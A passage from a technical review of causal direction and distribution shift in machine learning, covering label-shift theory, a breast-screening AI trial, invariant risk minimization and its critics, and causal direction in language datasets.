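The doctor who repaired the rule used test results from patients whose diagnoses were unknown. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, worked out how much such data can help in each direction. They consider m labelled examples from the old environment and n unlabelled ones from the new environment, and calculate how quickly a model's error approaches the lowest possible error. In the table, k is the number of values the cause can take, and the entries leave out constant factors:

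| What changes | Excess error when predicting the effect | Excess error when inferring the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | k/m | (k + 1)/(m + n) |
| Distribution of the cause | k/m | 1/n + k/(m + n) |
| Mechanism | Does not go to zero | k/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Both | Does not go to zero | (k + 1)/n |

The n never appears in the middle column, because unlabelled data don't help someone predicting an effect from its cause. If the test gets worse, the manager can't tell from a list of who is ill, however long, without some matching test results. When someone infers a cause from its effects, the distribution of the inputs depends on both the disease rate and the mechanism, so in principle enough unlabelled data can reveal both.

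When the mechanism by which causes produce effects changes, a model that infers causes from effects might be corrected without new labels, but a model that predicts effects from causes can't be. This difference complicates the claim that a task's causal direction predicts its robustness to distribution shift.

The advantage depends on the strong condition that different combinations of disease rate and mechanism produce different distributions of inputs. A single yes-or-no test doesn't satisfy it, just as the share of 9-shaped images couldn't show whether people were writing fewer 9s or writing them differently. Wu and colleagues warn about such cases.

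A blood measurement that follows one bell curve in ill patients and another in healthy ones partly meets the condition. With enough measurements, a statistician could recover both curves and the share of patients under each, but would need other evidence to know which curve describes the ill patients.

Wu and colleagues confirmed their results in a simulation with two labels and four possible inputs. When both parts of the distribution changed, the excess error of the model predicting effects stayed at about 0.34 even with 16,000 unlabelled examples, while the excess error of the model inferring causes kept shrinking. To make this possible, they fixed each label's input distribution in advance except for one unknown number. A hospital rarely knows this much about how a disease will look in its patients. The theory also assumes that the cause and effect have no common causes, which is often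 false in medicine.

### Advice for hospitals

Butler and colleagues say that if only the disease rate has changed, a hospital can keep using its old model to predict symptoms from the disease. They also say that if the change affects how the disease produces a symptom, the hospital can't use that symptom to detect the disease.

The second piece of advice is too strong if taken literally. The weaker test in the example is still useful, since a positive result raises the chance of illness from 0.50 to 0.86, but the doctor can't rely on the old figures without checking them. Butler and colleagues are less strict elsewhere, saying that unstable relationships aren't necessarily useless and that a weak shift may not justify a different model.

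They recommend that, before choosing a method, a hospital ask what produced each input and which of those processes might differ elsewhere. In one hypothetical case, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Reweighting the training data doesn't help because the measurements have changed, so the hospital needs to calibrate its equipment.

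Another of their cases shows why this advice differs from the feature claim. The task is to predict whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, using a blood or spinal fluid marker and a record of whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early, and others wait until symptoms are advanced. A model trained in a clinic that waits would overestimate the risk for patients elsewhere who get the drug early. Butler and colleagues suggest dropping the prescription and keeping the marker, because they expect the marker's relationship with the disease to be stable across clinics. Yet in their causal graph, brain degeneration causes the marker level, the prescription and the severity of the dementia, and neither input causes the severity.

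The disease rate needs tracking even when the symptoms are stable. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* considers tasks where every input is an effect and looks for the parts of the input that unstable factors don't influence. The best predictor built from those parts in one environment is also the best in the others if P(Y) is the same in all of them. If P(Y) changes, that guarantee no longer holds, although avoiding the unstable parts should still help.

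Adding a cause of the disease to a diagnostic model's inputs can make the model more robust to these changes. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) study cases where a patient characteristic, such as age or body mass index, affects both the disease and the measurement used to diagnose it. They prove that if only the distribution of this characteristic changes, a model that uses both the characteristic and the measurement remains correct, while a model that uses only the measurement generally doesn't.

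For example, suppose 10% of a clinic's younger patients and 50% of its older ones are ill, and the original test works equally well for both groups. A positive result means a 0.50 chance of illness for a younger patient and 0.90 for an older one. If the two groups are the same size, a doctor who ignores age will use a single figure of 0.79. That figure becomes wrong if the mix of ages changes, but the age-specific figures stay correct. The age-specific figures would also become wrong in an epidemic that made illness more common at every age.

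In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, the characteristic reversed the relationship between the measurement and the disease. A model trained on the measurement alone, when 40% of patients had the characteristic, did worse than chance once more than 80% had it, while the model with both inputs stayed as accurate as one built for the new population. But if the characteristic is correlated with the disease and doesn't cause it, including it can make a model less robust. A hospital therefore needs to know the causes of individual inputs as well as the direction of the whole task.

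### A breast screening system in London

A recent trial of an AI system for breast cancer screening shows these problems in practice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. They then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect care. They had used older images, mostly from 2016, to set the score above which the system would recall a woman for further tests.

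In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, but it ranked the images as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than one without, was 0.98 in both periods.

A change in the cancer rate can't plausibly explain the 11.3% recall rate. In the past mammograms, the system flagged 54.1% of women whose cancer was found within 39 months and 5.7% of the others. If those figures had still held, about 12% of the women would have needed to have cancer to produce that recall rate, up from 1.7% in the earlier data. Label-shift correction assumes that the figures do hold, so it would have wrongly estimated a sevenfold rise in breast cancer.

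The main change must therefore have been in P(X | Y), the distribution of images given the state of the breast. The scanner also affects the image and is a likely source of the change. Among the past mammograms, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two machines scanned different women. Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in the mix of patients and in the behaviour of the human readers. Raising the system's threshold reduced the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, although the second was still more than 5 points above the human rate.

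Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found a larger failure and a way to correct it without labels. They set the threshold of a mammography model using one manufacturer's scanners in the UK and tested it on another manufacturer's in Hungary. They measured performance with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The model scored 0.295 on the new scanner. Adjusting its outputs to match their distribution on the original scanners raised the index to 0.651. On scanners from two further manufacturers, the index was already about 0.6 and the adjustment barely changed it.

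This correction assumes that the disease rate stays roughly the same and that any change in the distribution of scores comes from the images, which is the opposite of what label-shift correction assumes. If cancer became more common, matching the distributions would hide part of the increase. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the source of a shift is unclear.

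Kelly and colleagues had some outside evidence about the source, because human readers were looking at the same mammograms. If cancer had risen sevenfold, the readers would have recalled many more women too, but they recalled no more than usual.

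## Coloured digits: invariant risk minimization and its critics

Kelly and colleagues had human readers to help them work out what had changed. Researchers without such outside evidence can compare several environments and look for inputs whose relationship with the target is the same in all of them. If the target's causes pass this test and its effects fail, an engineer can apply the feature claim without knowing in advance which inputs are causes.

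### Searching for stable inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called *invariant causal prediction*. If environments differ only in ways that don't interfere with Y itself, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, while the distribution of Y given another set of inputs may not be.

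For every possible set of inputs, the method fits a regression and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. It discards the sets that fail and returns the inputs common to all the sets that pass.

For example, suppose a statistician has data from two towns on contact with sick people, body temperature and infection. Contact is more common in the second town, and its clinic's thermometers read too high. Using no inputs fails, because infection is more common in the second town. Temperature fails, with or without contact, because a reading of 38 degrees corresponds to a different true temperature in each town. Contact alone passes, so the method returns contact.

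If only the thermometers had differed, infection would have been equally common in both towns and the empty set would have passed. Nothing belongs to the empty set, so the method would have returned nothing, even though contact is a cause. The method is designed to risk missing some or all of the causes so that it rarely returns a non-cause. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever that set passes, it contains every input the method returns, so the method returns a non-cause at most 5% of the time.

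Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, they could no longer detect a difference between the two kinds of data. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause, and the method would return it unless some set without it also passed.

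This method is unsuitable for images. The number of possible input sets doubles with each new input, so 20 inputs give about a million sets. The inputs are also pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest.

### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that can learn stable features from pixels. They introduce it with a small example:

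X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. An engineer who wants to predict Y could fit a regression on X₁, on X₂ or on both:

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficient | At σ² = 10 | At σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁: 1 | 1 | 1 |
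| X₂ only | X₂: σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | X₁: 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | X₂: σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. The coefficients in the other regressions change because they depend on how much noise separates each input from Y. X₁ differs from Y by noise with variance σ², and X₂ differs from Y by noise with variance 1, so the best combination gives X₂ σ² times the weight of X₁.

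The causal rule, which uses only X₁, is stable but much less accurate in these two environments, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method, pools the data and arrives at the rule 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂, which has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. In a new environment with σ² = 10, the causal rule would do better only if the variance of the noise in X₂ were above 11. But Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that works under any change to X₂, including one that sets it to a million, and only the causal rule has a bounded worst-case error.

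Methods that already existed in 2019 don't find this rule. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment still puts most of the weight on X₂, because X₂ predicts Y very well in both environments. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁, because the variance of the causal rule's errors is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

### The objective and its practical form

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) drops the requirement that the errors have the same spread, and asks only that the best prediction be the same. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. In a model that tells cows from camels, for instance, Φ might keep the animal's shape and discard the landscape. The objective is:

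minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e

The sum is the total error over the training environments, which ERM also minimizes. IRM adds the constraint, under which retraining the classifier on the same features in any single training environment must produce the same classifier.

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking any candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

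minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero, no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

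In the example, the gradient for the ERM rule is +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, but IRMv1 squares them before adding them. The causal rule has a gradient of zero in both environments, but its total error is 30, compared with 1.9 for the ERM rule, so it scores better on the IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 41. Choosing λ became one of the method's main practical problems.

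Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear models. They assume that Y depends linearly on some hidden variables plus independent noise. The d observed inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and others, which may include effects of Y, and it must be possible to recover the stable variables from the mixture. Suppose that a representation keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, and that it satisfies the constraint in more than

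d − r + d/r

training environments that differ enough from each other. Then it satisfies the constraint in every environment.

With ten inputs, the theorem requires more than seven environments when r = 5 and more than 19 when r = 1. This can be more than necessary. In the example above, the theorem requires more than three environments, but two are enough because the only linear rules with a zero gradient in both are the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero. Arjovsky and colleagues couldn't prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models, such as neural networks that process images.

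They also simulated larger versions of the example, with ten causes, ten effects and three environments. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the inputs, including real causes.

### Colouring the digits

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues created Coloured MNIST. They gave each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it 25% of the time to produce the final label. They then coloured the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

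A model that reads the digit perfectly and ignores the colour is therefore right 75% of the time everywhere. A model that looks only at the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues report these results, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
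| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM learned to rely mostly on colour. No rule based on the digit and the colour can be right more than 85% of the time on average in training, and ERM exceeded that, so its networks probably also memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher in the test, though its test accuracy was still 6 points below that of a network that couldn't see the colours.

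In Coloured MNIST, the digit causes the label and the label causes the colour, because Arjovsky and colleagues built the data that way. The dataset therefore tests the feature claim and doesn't compare a cause-to-effect task with an effect-to-cause task. Arjovsky and colleagues also favour the annotation reading of ordinary image labels.

It is also a test in which the effect was bound to be unreliable. Suppose an image contains a 7 but is green, so that the digit points to label 1 and the colour to label 0. If the swap rate is β, Bayes' rule gives the probability of label 1:

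0.75β / (0.75β + 0.25(1 − β))

This is 25% when β = 0.1, 43% when β = 0.2 and 96% when β = 0.9. If β had been 0.1 in every environment, the colour would still have been an effect of the label, but using it would have raised accuracy from 75% to 90%.

### Where the penalty fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Coloured MNIST to its essentials, with one binary input for the digit and another for the colour. With the original settings, both the full objective and its linear form, which IRMv1 approximates, lead to a rule that uses only the digit. They then changed the numbers slightly. They flipped the label 10% of the time and swapped the colour at rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test. With labels of +1 and −1 and a loss equal to half the squared error, they found:

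| Loss | ERM | Full IRM | Linear form of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, swap rate 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, swap rate 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, swap rate 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear form does worse than ERM in the test because it relies even more on colour. Its constraint excludes a rule only if rescaling the rule's predictions would improve them. One rule that satisfies the constraint predicts about 0.96 when the digit and the colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1. Rescaling doesn't improve these predictions at any swap rate, so the constraint still allows the rule however many environments are added. The rule also has a lower training error than the digit-only rule when the swap rates are low.

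This failure affects how confident the predictions are, not how many are correct. All three rules follow the digit when the digit and colour disagree, so they all classify 90% of the test cases correctly. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images with these settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The theory predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM. It didn't, but it lost the advantage it had with the original settings.

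Even the full objective can pick the wrong rule when several are stable. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two inputs that each predict Y the same way in every environment. One predicts equally well everywhere, while the other predicts slightly better in the training environments and worse elsewhere. IRM picks the second because it has the lower training error.

### Too few environments

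In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a more general model in which the label is +1 or −1. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while for others, called environmental features, the relationship varies. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and the classifier receives only a transformed mixture of all the features.

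If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the ideal predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of the unstable features looks stable. Suppose there are two unstable features, each with variance 1, and two training environments. For label +1, the features average 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, with the signs reversed for label −1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but for label +1 their sum averages 3 in both, with the same variance. A classifier based on the sum is right about 98% of the time in training and satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. In a new environment where the averages for label +1 are −1 and −2, it is right about 2% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there.

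Photographs may have hundreds of unstable features, and few datasets come from hundreds of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, IRM will select a predictor that uses unstable features over the ideal one, because that predictor has a lower training error.

For nonlinear mixtures, they construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the centres of the training environments and acts like an ERM predictor everywhere else. With many environmental features, almost none of the training data lie outside the regions around those centres, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment far from the training ones, almost all of the data lie outside those regions. If the unstable features have also reversed their relationship with the label, the predictor is nearly always wrong.

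This proves that a bad model can score well on the IRMv1 objective, but not that training would find that model. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the construction also needs test inputs that look different from the training inputs. Coloured MNIST doesn't provide them. Green 7s and red 7s appear in both training environments, though in different proportions from the test, so no network could apply the ERM rule to the test images and another rule to the training images. The construction may still apply to photographs of cows on beaches if the training photographs contain no beaches.

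### Choosing the settings without seeing the test

To get IRM's score of 66.9% on Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with many random settings and chose the one whose lowest accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, was highest. Kamath and colleagues note that this gave IRM a significant advantage over ERM, whose settings Arjovsky and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. This selection method also can't be used by anyone who has to choose a model before seeing data from the new environment.

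Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, examined how much such choices matter in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into several domains, and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried three ways of choosing each method's settings: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, on a training domain left out of training, or on the test domain itself.

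| How they chose the settings | Coloured MNIST: ERM | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| A left-out training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Coloured MNIST scores are averages over every choice of test domain, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9%. IRM clearly beat ERM on that dataset only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test domain to choose the settings. This is because colour predicts the label well in the usual training domains, so choosing the model that does best there favours models that rely on colour.

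IRM's small lead in the bottom row also comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%, even with access to data from the test domain. No other method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any of the three procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image. For instance, randomly changing an image's colours can stop a network from relying on colour. This requires no causal analysis, but the engineer must guess correctly that colour is unreliable.

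### When IRM has something to fix

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, offered an explanation for these disappointing results. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) is already stable, so there is no unstable relationship for IRM to remove, and they prove that ERM and IRM reach the same solution with similar amounts of data. But if some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, P(Y | X) can change, and ERM may rely on the wrong features even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models of this kind, they prove that IRM gets close to the ideal predictor with enough data and enough varied environments.

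They tested this with four versions of Coloured MNIST. In the original version, the label determines the colour. In a confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, so a common cause links the colour and the label. A hybrid version mixes these two. In the covariate-shift version, the labels are never flipped and the colours are random, but the researchers kept mainly images whose colour matched the label in training, and mainly mismatched ones in the test. With 60,000 training images, they found:

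| Version | Test error of ERM | Test error of IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original: label causes colour | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Confounded: shared cause | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 59.7% | 32.8% |
| Covariate shift: selected images | 8.2% | 9.6% |

These results match the theory, but IRM needed a lot of data. In the original version, its error was 75% with 5,000 images, the same as ERM's, and still 60% with 10,000. In the confounded version, its error with 60,000 images was only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty without looking at the test environment, but they considered only values of 10,000 and above. They had therefore already put stability ahead of training accuracy, which may be why they avoided the problem in DomainBed.

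A dialogue in the paper between two fictional students suggests that most DomainBed datasets resemble the covariate-shift version, because annotators would label the images in much the same way in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar observation about every dataset except Coloured MNIST. Another possible explanation in the dialogue is that, even with the right representation, photographs and sketches of birds may have such different features that the two domains don't overlap, in which case IRM offers no advantage. The paper tests neither explanation directly, but they predict that IRM should be more useful where the inputs include effects of the target, as they often do in the tabular data on which Nastl and Hardt later tried it.

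### Direction and stability

The four versions also separate two properties that the colour has in Coloured MNIST, being an effect of the label and being unstable. In the confounded version, the colour isn't an effect of the label, yet ERM fails almost as badly as in the original.

An unstable effect is not always dangerous. In the covariate-shift version, the colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, and in 10% of the test images. If the researchers had used the labels to determine the colours, at the same rates and still without flipping any labels, the joint distribution would have been exactly the same. The colour would then be an effect of the label, and just as unstable, but ERM would still reach an error of about 8%, because the digit fully determines the label and the colour adds no information. ERM does badly when an unstable input adds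 information that the stable inputs lack, and in Coloured MNIST the flipped labels guarantee this. It can also do badly when the sample is small. With only 1,000 images, ERM had an error of 47% in the covariate-shift version, presumably because colour is easier to learn than shape.

IRM also cannot determine which inputs cause the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the label as the cause of the stable features, but remark that the stable features could equally well cause the label. Kamath and colleagues likewise generate both the digit and the colour from the label, which gives the same data as generating the label from the digit. IRM keeps the digit in either case, because the relationship between the digit and the label is the same in every environment.

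The causal direction between digit and label matters when the label frequencies change. Suppose half the labels are 1, and the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. The share of 1s then rises to 70%. If the digit causes the label, and the share rose because people wrote more high digits, a high digit still has a 75% chance of being labelled 1. If the label causes the digit, that chance rises to 87.5%, so the digit no longer satisfies IRM's constraint, even though the mechanism that produces it hasn't changed.

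The medical test in the earlier example has the same problem, because a positive result became weaker evidence of illness once the disease was rarer. An engineer who applied IRM to data from before and after the change would have to reject the test as unstable. The method is therefore a poor fit for purely effect-to-cause tasks in which label shift is common, which are the tasks the original argument was about.

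### Choosing which relationship should be stable

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to solve this problem by letting the data determine what kind of stability to look for. They distinguish three causal structures, each with its own condition on the representation Φ(X):

| Structure | What should be the same in every environment |
|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | The distribution of Φ(X) for each label |
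| The inputs cause the label, and a hidden variable affects the inputs | The distribution of the label given Φ(X) |
| Some inputs cause the label and others are its effects, with a hidden common cause | The distribution of Φ(X) |

IRM looks for the kind of stability in the middle row. The medical test fails that condition when the disease rate changes, but it meets the top row's condition because it still detects 90% of ill patients. Requiring the top row's condition for every task would also be a mistake. If the task is to predict fever from infection, an outbreak makes infection more common both among people with a fever and among people without one. A model that had to keep those proportions constant would discard infection, even though it causes the fever.

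Their method, SaCRL, trains a representation while measuring how far it violates each condition, using a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent. The method gradually puts more weight on the condition that the representation can come closest to satisfying while still predicting well. Behnam and Wang prove that this identifies the right structure if one of the three is correct and the environments vary enough to tell them apart. In their experiments, SaCRL recovered the true structure in simulated data, beat methods with a fixed condition on Coloured MNIST, and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on three of the DomainBed datasets.

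The simulations are the most relevant of these results to the question of direction, because their true structure is known. Nobody knows for certain which structure the DomainBed photograph datasets have, and high accuracy on them could have other causes. High accuracy on Coloured MNIST can't show that a method has identified the structure either, because the digit satisfies all three conditions. The digit's distribution is the same in every environment, both overall and for each label, and so is the distribution of the label given the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noticed that methods based on the top row's condition could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM. Colour alone satisfies the bottom row's condition, because about half the images are red in every environment, so a method that enforced only that condition could keep the colour and discard the digit.

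## Text classification: what the order of data collection predicts

Behnam and Wang's method infers a dataset's causal structure from the data. With text, an engineer can sometimes look up the structure instead, because there may be a record of whether the input or the label came first. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, used this order to sort language tasks by causal direction and then checked whether published results fit the theory.

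Under their rule, X causes Y if someone produced X and someone then produced Y in response to it. For example, an English sentence causes the Spanish translation that someone makes from it. Order alone isn't enough, because a third variable might have caused both.

### Sorting tasks by what came first

Intent classification shows why the rule applies to datasets and not to tasks. A program predicts what the writer of a message wants, such as to report a missing bank card. If the writer states the intent before writing the message, the intent causes the text, and the program predicts a cause from its effect. If other people read the message and label it, the text causes the label, and the program predicts an effect from its cause.

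Suppose a postal strike leads many more customers to write about missing cards. Under independence of mechanisms, this is a label shift for the program trained on authors' stated intents and a covariate shift for the one trained on annotations, even if the messages are identical. As with handwritten digits, the causal direction depends on whether Y is what the author meant or what a reader saw.

Jin and colleagues sort other tasks as follows:

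| Direction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cause to effect | Summarizing articles, marking the grammar of sentences, extracting facts from text |
| Effect to cause | Inferring an author's attributes, inferring the sentiment behind a review |
| Depends on the dataset | Translation, question answering, intent classification |

Question answering is in the last row because its datasets were collected in opposite orders. For SQuAD, annotators received a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came first. For Natural Questions, people had typed the questions into a search engine before anyone looked for answers. Engineers often combine such datasets without regard to direction.

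The causal direction of sentiment classification is less clear than the table suggests. Grunenwald and colleagues also treat it as an effect-to-cause task, in which a feeling produces the words of a review. But Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that some reviewers choose a rating and then justify it, while others list the pros and cons before choosing one. In other datasets, an annotator guesses the rating from the review. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) notes that researchers using the standard Yelp, Amazon and app review datasets can't ask each reviewer whether the rating or the review came first. Sentiment classification, one of the main examples of effect-to-cause learning, may therefore mix both directions.

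### Why unlabelled text should help in only one direction

In *semi-supervised learning*, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples can improve the model only if P(X) carries information about P(Y | X). Independence of mechanisms rules this out if X causes Y, so Schölkopf and colleagues concluded that semi-supervised learning is pointless in that case. If Y causes X, P(X) may carry this information, as it did in their example with uniform noise.

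For example, a bank's unlabelled messages might fall into two groups, one full of words like "post" and "delivery" and the other full of words like "stolen" and "block". If customers' intents produced the messages, each group probably corresponds to an intent, and a few labelled messages are enough to tell which is which. But suppose the label is a clerk's decision about which messages to answer first, and the clerk prioritizes any message that mentions a date. Both groups could then contain priority and non-priority messages, and more unlabelled messages wouldn't help to tell them apart.

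The argument is weaker when annotators label the writer's intent. Annotators learned what such messages mean from people who wrote them with an intent, so their labels may group messages the same way the writers' intents do. Unlabelled text could then help even though the text came before the label.

Many tasks have inputs that are causes of the label and inputs that are effects of it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) finds that in these tasks the useful information in unlabelled data lies in the distribution of the effects given the causes. For instance, when inferring infection from contact and temperature, data from unlabelled patients help by showing how temperature varies among people with the same amount of contact.

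### The first test, in 2012

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction by reanalysing three sets of published results. They judged each dataset's causal direction themselves, and counted a dataset as effect-to-cause or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it.

The first set of experiments compared 11 semi-supervised methods with ordinary classifiers on eight datasets. The methods helped on most of the effect-to-cause or confounded datasets, but not significantly on the single cause-to-effect one. The next set tested *self-training*, in which a model labels new examples itself and then trains on them, on 26 datasets. It helped on several effect-to-cause or confounded datasets, but not significantly on any of the three cause-to-effect ones.

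The last set covered 31 regression datasets, which Schölkopf and colleagues sorted before analysing the results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven effect-to-cause datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest possible value for a two-sided test of this kind with seven datasets). It usually made little improvement on the nine cause-to-effect datasets (p = 0.65). These results fit the prediction, but with so few cause-to-effect datasets, the failure to find a benefit is weak evidence that there isn't one.

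### The test on language tasks

Jin and colleagues collected many more results, all from language tasks. They also studied *domain adaptation*, in which engineers train a model on a lot of labelled text from one source, such as news articles, then adjust it with a small labelled sample from another, such as medical notes. They predicted that adaptation would work better when the model predicts an effect from its cause, because P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes.

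| Average gain | Cause-to-effect results | Effect-to-cause results | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unlabelled text | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| From adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction. But the gains from unlabelled text on cause-to-effect tasks average 0.04 points with a standard deviation of 4.23, so the average combines large gains and large losses. If unlabelled text carried no useful information, large gains should be rare.

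The two groups also differ in their outputs. The cause-to-effect tasks include summarization and parsing, which produce a text or a grammatical structure, while the clearest effect-to-cause tasks choose from a short list of labels. Unlabelled text might help more with choosing from a short list for reasons unrelated to causation. Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias may affect their sample and that uneven research effort across tasks could exaggerate the gap. They also note that a hidden variable affecting both input and output would make the difference between directions less clear.

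One experiment avoided the problem of comparing different tasks. It encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is equally easy to do and undo, and added noise to the side treated as the effect by masking words, shuffling passages and inserting characters. When the English was the cause, a model that predicted the encrypted text scored 19.20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text that runs from 0 to 100, and unlabelled text added 1.84 points. A model that recovered the English scored only 7.75, but unlabelled text added 38.02 points. The results were similar when the encrypted text was the cause.

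Part of this striking difference may come from the method. The extra training on unlabelled text consisted of reconstructing clean text from noisy text, and recovering the cause in this experiment also requires removing noise. The model that predicted the effect had random noise in its target, which no training could have helped it predict.

### Why a gain from adaptation doesn't measure robustness

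The adaptation figures measure gain, which is the adapted model's score on the new text minus the unadapted model's score on the same text. They don't directly test the task claim, because a fragile model whose score fell sharply on the new text can show a large gain.

Suppose two models both score 90% on news. On medical notes, one drops to 70% and recovers to 80% after adaptation, while the other drops to 87% and rises to 88%. The first gains ten points from adaptation and the second gains one, but the second is more robust because it loses less accuracy on medical notes and scores higher on them both before and after adaptation.

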